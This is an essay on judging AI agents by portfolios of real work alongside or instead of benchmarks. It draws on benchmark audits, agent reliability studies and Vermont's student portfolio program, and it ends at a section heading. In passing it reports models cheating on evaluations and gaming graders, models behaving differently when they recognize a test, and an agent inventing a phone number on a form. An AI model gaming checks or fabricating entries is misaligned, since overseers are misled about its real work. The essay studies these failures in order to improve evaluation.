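# Evaluating AI agents by portfolios of real work collected over time

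## Benchmark runs, AI agents and portfolios of work

An AI agent's portfolio is a dated collection of the real tasks it received, the outputs it produced and the grades those outputs earned. Portfolios can be used instead of benchmarks or alongside them. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, and benchmarks remain the usual way to measure what an AI system can do. Schools and employers have long judged people by collections of their work. There is no single established portfolio method for AI agents, so the evidence on how well one would work comes partly from the use of portfolios to judge people and partly from recent studies of agents doing real jobs.

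An AI agent is an AI model together with the software, instructions, tools and memory that let it carry out tasks. For example, a firm might use an agent to process incoming invoices. The agent opens each email, reads the attached invoice, looks for the matching purchase order and enters the amount in the accounts. It then either schedules the payment or passes the case to a clerk. The model reads the documents and chooses the next step. The software around the model, called the scaffold, gives it access to the mailbox and the accounting system, manages its steps and controls when it stops.

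An agent's performance depends on its scaffold as well as its model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models in different scaffolds. On a test of reproducing the computations in research papers, a scaffold built for that job beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons. On a small coding test, the specialized scaffold won 11 of 12. A grade therefore applies to the whole agent, and if the firm changes its invoice agent's scaffold, it has a different agent even if the model is the same.

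One invoice, with the entry the agent made for it, is a work sample: a piece of the actual job, as opposed to a question about the job. Suppose the firm keeps the samples from March to August, dates each one, and asks an accountant to mark every entry right or wrong. The firm now has a portfolio, and the accountant is its grader (a program or another AI model can also be a grader). Two further records sit behind the portfolio:

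- The attempt register lists every task the agent received and every try it made, including tries whose output someone discarded. If the agent needed three tries to read a blurred scan and the clerk kept only the last, the portfolio shows one correct entry and the register shows three attempts.
- The log is the step-by-step record of what the agent did while producing an output. From the log, the accountant can find out whether the agent checked the purchase order or just repeated last month's figure, which happened to be right.

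### How a benchmark run produces a score

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) defines agent evaluations as tests of whether a model can use tools over many turns to solve a complex problem, such as debugging software. A benchmark run is one scored pass over a fixed set of such tasks under specified conditions.

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, is a good example of how benchmark runs work, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. Each task starts from a problem report that the maintainers of an open-source project have already resolved. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must change the code to solve the problem. Hidden tests then run on the result. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others pass on the old code and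 should still pass, which guards against a fix that breaks something else. The agent passes the task only if every test passes, and its score is the share of tasks it passes. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, three engineers to each, and kept 500 as a cleaner set called SWE-bench Verified.

In a benchmark run, every agent faces the same tasks, so no agent can score higher because it drew easier ones. A program grades the work, which makes a run cheap, and other people can repeat it. Kapoor and colleagues made 21,730 task attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than two dollars an attempt. A full pass over the cheapest benchmark cost $13 on average, and one over the most expensive cost more than $450. They left one expensive model off that last benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. In practice, comparisons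 are often less controlled than the design allows. Before their study, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of their models in the same scaffold.

Benchmarks have also influenced how AI developed. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how poor results on a US defense agency's speech benchmark in 1987 helped bring on a long slump in AI funding, and how a neural network's win on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 set off the current boom. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, author of a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning".

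### The known faults of benchmarks

SWE-bench tasks leak into training data because they come from public code, which developers use to train models. To find out how much models had memorized, OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns on each task. All three could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. OpenAI also found signs that models do better on problems they have seen in training, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

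An agent with internet access can look up an answer during the run even if it hasn't memorized it. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases of this on a web-research benchmark. NIST, the US standards agency and CAISI's parent body, cites a test by the company Scale AI. In that test, blocking Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, lowered models' performance by about 15%.

Scoring programs can also be exploited. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated auditor that reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving a single task. On SWE-bench, for example, the scoring program relied on test results that the agent's own submission could alter. The study shows that such exploits are possible, but not how much they have affected published scores. However, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating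 behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked attempted to cheat on some of its hacking tests. CAISI searched the logs of its own evaluations and found both leaked solutions and attempts to game the grader. Some of these problems can be fixed. On four benchmarks with sounder designs, Wang and colleagues cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to under 10%.

Scoring can also fail correct work. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix under any other name failed. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for. The 138 were problems that an earlier OpenAI model had not consistently solved, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. But the flawed problems, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the benchmark's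 500, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Much of the remaining room for improvement therefore consisted of tasks that a competent programmer could fail. GPT-5.2 nonetheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in at least one case its written reasoning drew on remembered release notes for the software.

Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the leading agents score so close to the maximum that the benchmark stops separating them. This now happens quickly. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that the best score on the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a successor benchmark OpenAI had recommended, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. If only about 70% of the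 tasks are sound, an agent that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks making up at least roughly a tenth of the benchmark. Lax tests or remembered answers could each explain that. Ganhotra proposes publishing no leaderboard without an audit trail, a record of what reviewers checked and removed, what unstated requirements the tests contain, and what anyone did about leaks.

The last fault is the choice of tasks. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the old recipe for a reasoning benchmark as text only, easy to grade, and short enough for a human expert to finish in several hours. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers this recipe obsolete and wants designers to give up at least one of these features, even though that takes more time and money. The preference for easy grading affects what a test can measure. For example, a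 program can check whether the invoice agent entered the right amount, but it is much harder to score whether the agent should have phoned a supplier whose bank details had suddenly changed, so a designer is likely to leave that out.

A pass-or-fail score also hides how much failures differ. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details while attempting the task. Likewise, the firm with the invoices would see the same score for an agent that sends a doubtful bill to the clerk and one that pays a fraudster.

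These complaints extend well beyond coding. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies of benchmark shortcomings. One criticism it covers is that "one-time testing logic" does not account for how AI systems interact with people and other software.

### Where the portfolio idea comes from

In MIT Technology Review in March 2026, Angela Aristidou similarly proposed judging AI over longer periods, inside the real workflows where people use it. For the invoice agent, that would mean following it through the end of a quarter and the week when a large supplier changes its invoice format. Chowdhury and Kumar argue for something similar in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*. They accept benchmark scores as snapshots and want companies to test AI within particular product workflows, before release and in production. Chowdhury and Kumar both run organizations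 that do such evaluations, so they have a stake in whether companies adopt them.

Neither proposal requires anyone to keep the work itself. The idea of keeping it has older sources. Teachers have long collected students' writing and mathematics over a year, and in the early 1990s Vermont made such collections part of its statewide assessment. In hiring, designers and architects show past projects, and personnel psychologists study work-sample tests, in which an applicant does a piece of the job under observation. Reliability engineering, the study of how often equipment fails, relies on records of operating hours and failures. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, draw on that field when they write that people trust an aircraft because it flies repeatedly, within tolerances and in different weather, and that one flight would not earn the same trust. They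 want evaluators of agents to look for the same consistency over time.

The older traditions disagree about whether a record can be selective, which will matter for AI. Designers show only their best pieces, and nobody considers this dishonest. But a record of engine failures would be worthless if an engineer chose entries that way. The word "portfolio" implies selecting the best work, so the attempt register needs a separate name.

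AI researchers are developing similar evaluations under other names, such as "open-world evaluations", which set agents long, messy tasks in real settings. Epoch AI welcomes one such collaboration, CRUX, whose members evaluate AI on tasks where no program can grade the result. Epoch AI also suggests using judges from professions whose members already assess each other's work. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, graded AI solutions by the criteria they used for the human contestants. Other tests could be whether an AI system can publish a law review article or win a short-story contest. Each such result would be a dated, graded piece of real work, and a series of them would be close to a portfolio.

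### Five claims a certificate might make

People will want to rely on a portfolio for decisions. The firm may wish to let its agent pay invoices without a clerk, and the agent's vendor may wish to show the record to the next customer. Suppose an auditor examines six months of invoices and writes a certificate. It could make any of five claims:

1. The agent once did X. This is an existence claim: the agent has produced a certain result at least once. It has, say, correctly matched an invoice in a foreign currency to an order that arrived in two deliveries.
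2. The agent succeeds at a stated rate. A rate claim needs both a share and a kind of task, for example that the agent correctly enters 98% of domestic invoices under $5,000. The other 2% is its failure rate on invoices of that kind.
3. The agent is better than another agent. It makes fewer errors than a rival product, or than last year's version, on the same kind of invoice.
4. A severe failure is rarer than a stated rate. The agent pays a fraudulent invoice less than once in 100,000. Here the certificate singles out one kind of error for its cost, however well the agent does otherwise.
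5. The agent will behave well in conditions the record does not contain. The firm may open an office abroad, the tax rules may change, or a fraudster may study how the agent reads its mail.

Readers easily mistake one of these for another. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a vendor's slides and reorganizes a team around the model. The figure is a success rate on 500 fixed tasks from public software projects, but the director has taken it as a promise about how the model will do on the company's own code, which was never in the test.

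## What repeated ordinary work shows that one test run does not

A portfolio of ordinary work differs from a single benchmark run in three ways. The agent does similar work hundreds of times. It also works under real conditions. The invoice agent, for example, deals with the firm's own suppliers and software, and people act on what it enters. Finally, the work continues over time, so the entries in June may depend on what the agent did in May.

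Benchmarks can also provide repetition, and in a purer form, because an evaluator can give an agent exactly the same task eight times, whereas the firm's agent normally processes each invoice once. A benchmark can imitate real conditions to some extent, for example by making a tool fail halfway through a task. It can also imitate elapsed time by making later tasks depend on earlier ones. But it can't easily reproduce a particular firm's mix of work, and a run that takes an afternoon misses periodic events such as the end of a quarter.

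### Two agents with the same score

Suppose Agent A has a 90% chance of succeeding each time it tries any task, and each try is independent of the others. Agent B always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails the rest. Both would score about 90% on a single run.

If the evaluator runs each task eight times, A succeeds in all eight runs on about 43% of the tasks (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43), while B does so on 90%. If the evaluator instead counts a task as solved when at least one of the eight runs succeeds, A scores higher, because it solves practically every task and B still solves 90%. One reason to keep an attempt register is that a vendor who shows only A's best try at each task can make A look as if it never fails.

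Either agent could be the better choice for the firm. If B's failures are all handwritten invoices, the firm can send those to the clerk and let B do the rest without errors. It can't do this with A, because A might get any invoice wrong. But the firm can reduce A's errors by running it three times on each invoice and taking the majority answer, since at least two of the runs will be right about 97% of the time. Repeated runs don't help with B, because it fails on the same invoices each time.

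Since the agent sees each invoice once, the accountant can use a portfolio to tell A from B only indirectly, by sorting the errors by supplier, currency and format. Errors concentrated in one category suggest an agent like B, and errors spread across all of them suggest one like A. If the pattern is unclear, the firm can rerun a sample of old invoices on a copy of its accounting system, which turns part of the portfolio into a small benchmark.

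### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured differences of this kind in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve metrics for them.

They used two benchmarks and ran every task five times. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. They kept only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

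| Dimension | What the metrics measure | Results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and use similar resources | Outcome consistency was low in all models. Agents picked similar actions each time but varied the order, and resource use varied a lot, especially on GAIA |
| Robustness (3) | How much of its normal success rate an agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats change, and when someone rewords the instructions | Most models coped well with tool failures and format changes. Some were much more sensitive to rewording than others |
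| Predictability (3) | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate (calibration), whether its confidence is higher on tasks it gets right (discrimination), and a score that combines the two | Calibration improved in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it fell in some of the newest models |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a stated rule, and how serious the violations are | Recent models broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation |

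Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency by taking the share of runs that succeed on each task, *p*, computing (2*p* − 1)², and averaging the results over all tasks. The score is 1 if every task either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if every task succeeds in exactly half its runs. With very many runs, Agent A would score 0.64 and Agent B would score 1. With only five runs per task, A would average about 0.71, because a short series of runs often makes an agent look more consistent than it is.

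Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. Across models released over 24 months, they found that overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, and that it improved more slowly than accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. One possible reason is that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so they vary more between runs.

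Predictability was better on the 26 clean τ-bench tasks than on the full set of 50. This makes sense because an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Faulty tasks therefore distort the measurement of predictability as well as accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues point out that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, so consistency still matters. They accept that it would stop being a separate concern if models improved enough to succeed every time. I think the limits of their data are more serious. They used two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and had an AI model judge safety.

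### Separating hard tasks from an erratic agent

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured run-to-run variation with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which medical researchers use to check whether repeated measurements agree. Results vary for two reasons: some tasks are harder than others, and the agent does differently on the same task from one run to the next. The ICC is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

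ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance within tasks)

Agent A has an ICC of 0 because its tasks are equally hard and all the variation is luck, while Agent B has an ICC of 1.

Mustahsan and colleagues ran each of GAIA's questions 64 times. On the hardest level, GPT-4o with web search answered 6.6% correctly and had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.304, so about 70% of the variance came from random variation between runs of the same question. GPT-5 with web search answered 44.2% correctly and had an ICC of 0.629. The researchers conclude that GPT-5 was more capable and more consistent.

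The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow. Their figures imply that the variance within tasks roughly doubled, from about 0.04 for GPT-4o to 0.09 for GPT-5. GPT-4o varied little because it nearly always failed. GPT-5's ICC was higher because its results differed much more between tasks, which outweighed the increase in variance within tasks. The outcome-consistency metric from Rabanser and colleagues would score GPT-4o higher, at about 0.83 against 0.62 for GPT-5. Neither score means much without the success rate, because an agent that always fails would also get a perfect consistency score.

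On FRAMES, a benchmark whose questions require combining several documents, the more accurate agent had the lower ICC. GPT-5 with search scored 77% with an ICC of 0.496, and GPT-4o with search scored 64% with an ICC of 0.735. This comparison used only 50 of the benchmark's 824 questions.

Measuring consistency takes many runs. The ICC settled after 8 to 16 runs per question on GAIA's two easier levels and after about 32 on the hardest. With two runs, the estimate for GPT-4o on the hardest level was 0.428 instead of 0.304. For estimating average accuracy, however, adding tasks helps more than repeating them. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 attempts in total, in which the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs of the same task. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

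A portfolio is the extreme case of this, with a great many tasks and one run of each. The firm can therefore use it to estimate efficiently how often the invoice agent succeeds on its invoices, but it provides little evidence of whether the agent would succeed on the same invoice tomorrow.

### Typical and maximum performance

Personnel psychologists have studied how people's work during a test differs from their ordinary work. Maximum performance is what someone can do when trying as hard as possible for a short time. Typical performance is what they do from day to day. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli (1988) named three conditions that produce maximum performance: the worker knows that someone is evaluating the work, accepts an instruction to do their best, and has to sustain that effort only briefly.

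One study compared typical and maximum performance in two samples of supermarket cashiers, 635 and 735 people from 12 chains. It measured typical performance by the cashiers' speed and cancelled entries on ordinary shifts, and maximum performance by short timed checks. The two measures were only weakly related, so the timed checks were a poor guide to who was fast on an ordinary shift. A later meta-analysis, *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance* (2012), found a correlation of 0.42, which means that one measure accounts for about 18% of the variance in the other. The correlation varied with the complexity of the task, how researchers measured performance and where they did the study.

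Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, tested whether motivation explains the gap between watched and unwatched work. They had 138 people look up hardware prices on two retailers' websites for an hour and a half. About halfway through, the experimenter returned and watched for five minutes. Participants spent 70% of their time on the task before being watched, 82% during those five minutes, and 59% afterwards. They entered 0.65 correct prices a minute before, 0.87 during, and 0.70 afterwards. Effort explained the difference between the watched period and the one before it. Search strategies also contributed to the difference between the watched period and the one after it, so motivation doesn't fully explain the gap even for people.

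Software doesn't get bored, so the human correlations can't simply be carried over to agents. But an agent's test performance can still differ from its daily performance, because the three conditions have rough counterparts for software:

- Awareness of evaluation carries over most directly. AI models increasingly recognize when they are in a test, and they may behave differently as a result.
- The counterpart of trying hard is the money and care that people put into the run. An evaluator may choose the best scaffold, allow a large budget and fix problems in a rehearsal. A firm that pays for every invoice may choose a cheaper setup.
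- A short test leaves an agent less to keep track of. Over a long job it can lose information that someone gave it at the start.

The firm can reduce these differences by testing the agent with the same scaffold and budget it will use every day, which is easier than getting a job applicant to behave normally in an interview.

An agent may also do worse in a benchmark than at work, whereas a person's maximum performance is by definition at least as good as their typical performance. For example, an agent may fail a test task because it can't pass a website's check that the user is human. At work, a clerk would complete that check in seconds.

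Sackett later added that maximum performance is what someone can produce on demand. He can make seven of ten basketball free throws when he concentrates, but making ten in a row by luck wouldn't count as his maximum. By that standard, an agent's best result out of many tries may not even show its maximum performance.

### Open-world evaluations

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) list five typical features of open-world evaluations: a live setting, a task that would take a person days or weeks, very few tasks, human help with incidental obstacles, and analysis that relies more on logs than on a score. An evaluation doesn't need all five to qualify.

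Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's office for several weeks, with real customers and money. According to the essay version of *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, the agent lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, invented facts and excessive discounts. In a second phase with newer models, the agent made a profit each week, but Wall Street Journal journalists still talked it into giving everything away.

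CRUX is a collaboration of researchers from academia, government, civil society and industry who plan to run such evaluations regularly. In its first experiment, an agent had to build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The researchers deliberately chose an app that was easy to write, because they wanted to see whether the agent could handle the rest of the process, including security certificates, a privacy policy, Apple's forms and a review by Apple's staff. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called OpenClaw and gave it a virtual Mac and the necessary accounts. Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and $50. They also found and fixed problems through two rehearsals that stopped short of submitting an app.

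The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it within about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. The agent spent $25 of that on building and submitting the app, and the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through the wait, it reorganized these checks unprompted and cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

People had to step in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent couldn't find login details that the researchers had already given it. The logs also show that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, which nobody noticed during the run. The researchers had told it that this was an evaluation and that they would count avoidable requests for help, and they acknowledge that this may have encouraged it to invent the number.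 Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing.

The experiment shows that an agent can publish an iPhone app with very little help, but not how often it would succeed, since an agent that succeeds one time in five could have produced the same result. Kapoor and colleagues were looking for the upper limit of what agents can do, as an early warning to companies like Apple, and they say that a single success may reveal little about a typical attempt. They also warn that such experiments can't rank agents, because differences between runs can be larger than differences between agents. Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the experiment didn't test how the agent would respond to a rejection.

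CRUX therefore combines real conditions with something close to maximum performance. A firm's portfolio would also have real conditions, but it would cover hundreds of tasks, without rehearsals or a generous budget. However, few firms will read their logs as closely as the CRUX team did, and without the logs, the invented phone number would have looked like a normal form entry.

### Work that builds on earlier work

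An agent's past work can affect its later work. If the invoice agent records a supplier under the wrong tax code in March, every later payment to that supplier may contain the same mistake. Most benchmarks give the agent a fresh start on each task, so they can't show this.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *DeliverBench*, a benchmark of 11 professional projects that they reconstructed from real materials with 13 experts. The projects include an audit of IT controls, a set of legal contracts and an interior design job. Each has between 6 and 21 subtasks, for a total of 150. The agent keeps its files from one subtask to the next and has to work from them, including any mistakes in them. 64% of the input files arrive after the project has started. An AI judge scores each subtask when the agent submits it, then scores the final set of documents as a whole.

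The best of the seven agents, which used Claude Opus 5, averaged 79.8 out of 100 on subtasks and 65.0 on final delivery. All seven averaged 11.3 to 18.5 points lower on final delivery than on subtasks. Final delivery also scored lower in 69 of the 77 individual results. In a financial due diligence project, the Claude agent averaged 88.4 on the subtasks, but its final package scored 54.6.

Many of the failures occurred because agents updated one document but not another. In the due diligence project, the client corrected a payment from about 48 million yuan to 42 million. One agent wrote the new amount in its change note but left the old one in the schedule used for the calculations. In another project, an agent recorded in its closing memo that some missing data had arrived, but left the missing data in its task list as the reason for the delay.

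Agents sometimes repaired their own earlier work, too. In a forensic accounting project, the Claude agent scored zero on the second subtask because it hadn't submitted a required workbook. During the third subtask, it noticed the omission and rebuilt the workbook, with 3,327 transactions. It finished with the best score on that project, 84.1. A benchmark of separate tasks would have recorded the zero without showing that the agent later fixed the problem.

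Some of the drop from subtask scores to final scores comes from a different and stricter test, so the drop doesn't measure only how errors accumulate. The final assessment adds requirements, such as that all the documents agree with each other, and a sufficiently serious fault sets the whole score to zero. To isolate the effect of inherited mistakes, an evaluator could replace the agent's earlier files with correct ones and see how much its later scores improve. Liu and colleagues left the agent's own files in place because that is what happens in a real project.

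DeliverBench also reports only one result for each agent on each project, so a low score could reflect a weak agent or an unlucky run. The clients were simulated, and the agents averaged between 2 and 10.5 hours on projects that had originally taken weeks or months. The study therefore reproduces the way later work depends on earlier work, but not the passage of time. Over several months, the vendor may change the agent's model or scaffold, and users may find defects in work they have already accepted. If the agent underpays a supplier in May, the supplier might not complain until July, and the portfolio may count the payment as a success until then.

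## How portfolios of student work were scored

Schools tried to score collections of ordinary work long before anyone needed to do so for AI agents. One of the best-documented attempts was in Vermont, the first US state to make portfolios central to its statewide assessment. Researchers from RAND, a policy research organization, evaluated the program from its pilot stage. *Can Portfolios Assess Student Performance and Influence Instruction?* (Koretz, Stecher and colleagues, 1993) covers the first statewide year, 1991-92, and *The Evolution of a Portfolio Program* (Koretz, Stecher and colleagues, 1994) covers the second.

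Vermont previously had no regular statewide assessment. Its education officials wanted one that would let them compare schools and improve teaching, without the distortions they thought conventional tests had caused in other states. Daniel Koretz of RAND had warned them in 1988 that these goals required different designs. Schools are easiest to compare if every student does the same tasks under the same conditions, but the officials also wanted teachers to keep their freedom over what to teach and how, so the program was a compromise.

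### Five to seven best pieces

The program covered mathematics and writing in grades 4 and 8 (about ages 9 and 13). In mathematics, students picked five to seven "best pieces" from the year's work, usually with some advice from their teacher. The state asked for a mix of puzzles, applications of familiar mathematics, and investigations. One sample puzzle was to time 15 minutes with a seven-minute and an eleven-minute hourglass. In one investigation, students cut squares of different sizes from the corners of a sheet of graph paper to find which size made the open box with the greatest volume.

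The state's testing contractor chose which students' portfolios to score, so teachers couldn't send in only those of their strongest students. Volunteer teachers then graded every piece on seven criteria, each with a four-point scale. Four of the criteria concerned problem solving:

- whether the student understood the task
- how they approached it
- why they made their decisions along the way
- what they concluded or generalized from the result

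The other three criteria were mathematical language, mathematical representations and clarity of presentation. On the first of the seven, for example, a 1 meant the student had totally misunderstood the task, and a 4 meant they had generalized or extended it. No criterion scored only whether the answer was right. A full portfolio received between 35 and 49 separate marks.

For the writing portfolio, students chose their best piece and added several others of required types, such as a poem or story and a response to a book or event. Graders marked the best piece on five criteria, including purpose, organization and grammar, and then marked the rest of the portfolio together on the same criteria. The state also gave standardized "Uniform Tests" in both subjects, and RAND could compare those scores with the portfolio scores.

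### Agreement between graders

Two people independently scored a sample of the portfolios to check the grading. The table shows the correlations between their scores. A correlation of 1 would mean they ranked the students identically, and 0 would mean their scores were unrelated.

| Subject and grade | One criterion, 1992 | One criterion, 1993 | Total score, 1992 | Total score, 1993 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
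| Mathematics, grade 4 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics, grade 8 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Writing, grade 4 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Writing, grade 8 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Raters agreed more on total scores than on scores for a single criterion, because some of the errors cancel out when many marks are added. But the state wanted to report each criterion separately. Knowing that a class is weak at explaining its decisions is more useful to a teacher than a single total.

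The first-year scores were unreliable enough that RAND urged Vermont to release them only for the state as a whole, as Rothman (1992) reported in Education Week. Even at that level, some statistics were unusable. The average grade 4 score for mathematical representations was 2.3, with a margin of error of only about 0.05, because the errors in a large number of scores mostly cancel. But those errors still distort the share of students at each level. A harsh grader turns one true 3 into a 2 and a lenient grader turns another into a 4, so unreliable grading puts too many students at the extremes and too few in the middle. Similarly, a firm whose graders score an agent's work from 1 to 4 might know the average quality quite precisely and still overestimate how often the work is terrible.

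The averages for individual schools were also too unreliable to use, mainly because many Vermont schools were so small that a few strong or weak students could move the average.

Agreement between graders improved a lot in mathematics in the second year, but hardly at all in writing. The graders had worked at seven sites in 1992, but in 1993 they all worked at one, where they had more standardized training and heard the same discussions during repeated calibration sessions. Koretz and colleagues think this may explain the improvement in mathematics, although they had no comparison group. *Even as Popularity Soars, Portfolios Encounter Roadblocks* (Viadero, 1995) reports that by 1994 the grade 8 correlations had reached 0.83 in mathematics and 0.69 in writing.

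To test whether graders disagreed because they were tired or careless, RAND had mathematics graders score two portfolios on the third day of the 1993 session and again on the fifth. If the errors were random, graders would disagree with themselves as much as with each other. In grade 8, their total scores correlated 0.92 with their own earlier scores and 0.79 with another grader's. The graders evidently had stable but different ideas of what good work looked like, and more training might bring those ideas closer together.

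The 35 to 49 marks also contained less information than the same number of independent marks would, because a grader's opinion of one aspect of a portfolio affected the marks they gave for other aspects. In grade 4 mathematics in 1992, scores on two different criteria had an average correlation of 0.35 when the same grader gave both and 0.20 when different graders did.

Graders agreed somewhat more in other places. ASCD's *Synthesis of Research / Portfolio Research* (1994) describes Pittsburgh's writing portfolios as a success, with correlations between graders of 0.60 to 0.70, even though the portfolios' contents varied widely. Those correlations were not far above the ones for Vermont's total writing scores in 1993. Drew Gitomer, who consulted on the Pittsburgh project, attributed its results to the time teachers had spent looking at students' writing and agreeing on what made it good.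 A small study in an elementary school found a correlation of 0.82, with more uniform portfolios and graders from a district with a long history of scoring writing.

### Generalizability theory

Score reliability is how closely two scores for the same student would agree if they came from different work and different graders. It is a stricter standard than agreement between graders, who may agree perfectly about a portfolio that gives a misleading picture of the student.

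Researchers use generalizability theory, a statistical method, to estimate how much of the variance in individual marks comes from each of several sources. They then estimate how much of the variance from each source would remain after averaging over a given number of pieces and graders.

The starting point is a single mark, given by one grader to one piece on one criterion. Koretz and colleagues divided the variance of these marks into five parts. These are the percentages for grade 4 mathematics, averaged over the seven criteria:

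| Source of variance | Meaning | 1992 | 1993 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students (S) | Some students generally do better work than others | 14 | 15 |
| Graders (G) | Some graders are more lenient than others | 9 | 2 |
| Students by graders (SG) | A grader likes a particular student's work more or less than other graders do | 6 | 5 |
| Students by pieces (SP) | A student's pieces differ in quality | 23 | 31 |
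| Residual (E) | Everything else, including disagreements about particular pieces | 48 | 47 |

Vermont wanted to measure only the differences between students. For this purpose, the rest is noise. If *r* graders each mark the same *p* pieces, the reliability of the student's average score is:

reliability = S / (S + G/*r* + SG/*r* + SP/*p* + E/(*r* × *p*))

With one grader and seven pieces, the 1993 figures give:

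15 / (15 + 2 + 5 + 31/7 + 47/7) = 15 / 33.1 ≈ 0.45

Testing experts generally want a reliability of at least 0.90 before they report results for individual students. Vermont didn't plan to report those, but schools could have. Doubling the portfolio to 14 pieces would raise the reliability only to about 0.54, and even this is optimistic because it assumes that the second seven pieces would be like the first, although the student had supposedly put the best ones in already. Koretz and colleagues estimated that using two graders instead of one would raise the reliability to 0.56, and using three would raise it to 0.61. Giving each of the seven pieces to a different grader would have about the same effect as doubling the number of pieces.

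The main obstacle was that each student's work was uneven. A fourth-grader might explain the hourglass puzzle very well and make no progress on the paper box. The variance between one student's pieces (31) was twice the variance between students (15), so a single piece was a poor guide to the next. If all the other noise disappeared, seven pieces would still give a reliability of only 15 / (15 + 31/7), or 0.77. Adding pieces would reduce the effect of uneven work but not of a grader's own leanings, so with a single grader the reliability could never exceed 15 / (15 + 2 + 5), or 0.68, however many pieces the portfolio contained. For agents, the limit set by the grader matters more than the limit set by the number of pieces, because their output is practically unlimited.

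Some of the unevenness arose because students chose different tasks, some harder than others. Koretz and colleagues couldn't separate a task's difficulty from the student's particular strengths. A benchmark gives every agent the same tasks, so no agent gets a harder set than another, but two agents may still be good at different tasks.

Koretz and colleagues estimated that total mathematics scores in 1993 had a reliability of 0.63 in grade 4 and 0.71 in grade 8. These estimates are lower than the agreement between graders, 0.72 and 0.79, because they also account for variation from the choice of pieces. Reaching a reliability of even 0.85 would have required more than 25 pieces per student and at least two graders per piece, which amounts to over three hours of grading per portfolio.

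The intraclass correlation that Mustahsan and colleagues used for AI agents comes from the same kind of calculation, but they put the differences between tasks in the numerator, whereas here those differences count as noise. Both coefficients depend on who or what is tested, as well as on the test. If all the fourth-graders in Vermont were about equally good at mathematics, S would be close to zero and so would the reliability, even with excellent graders. Score reliability therefore matters most to someone who wants to compare agents. A firm that wants to know the failure rate of its one invoice agent needs a different calculation.

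### Different rules in different classrooms

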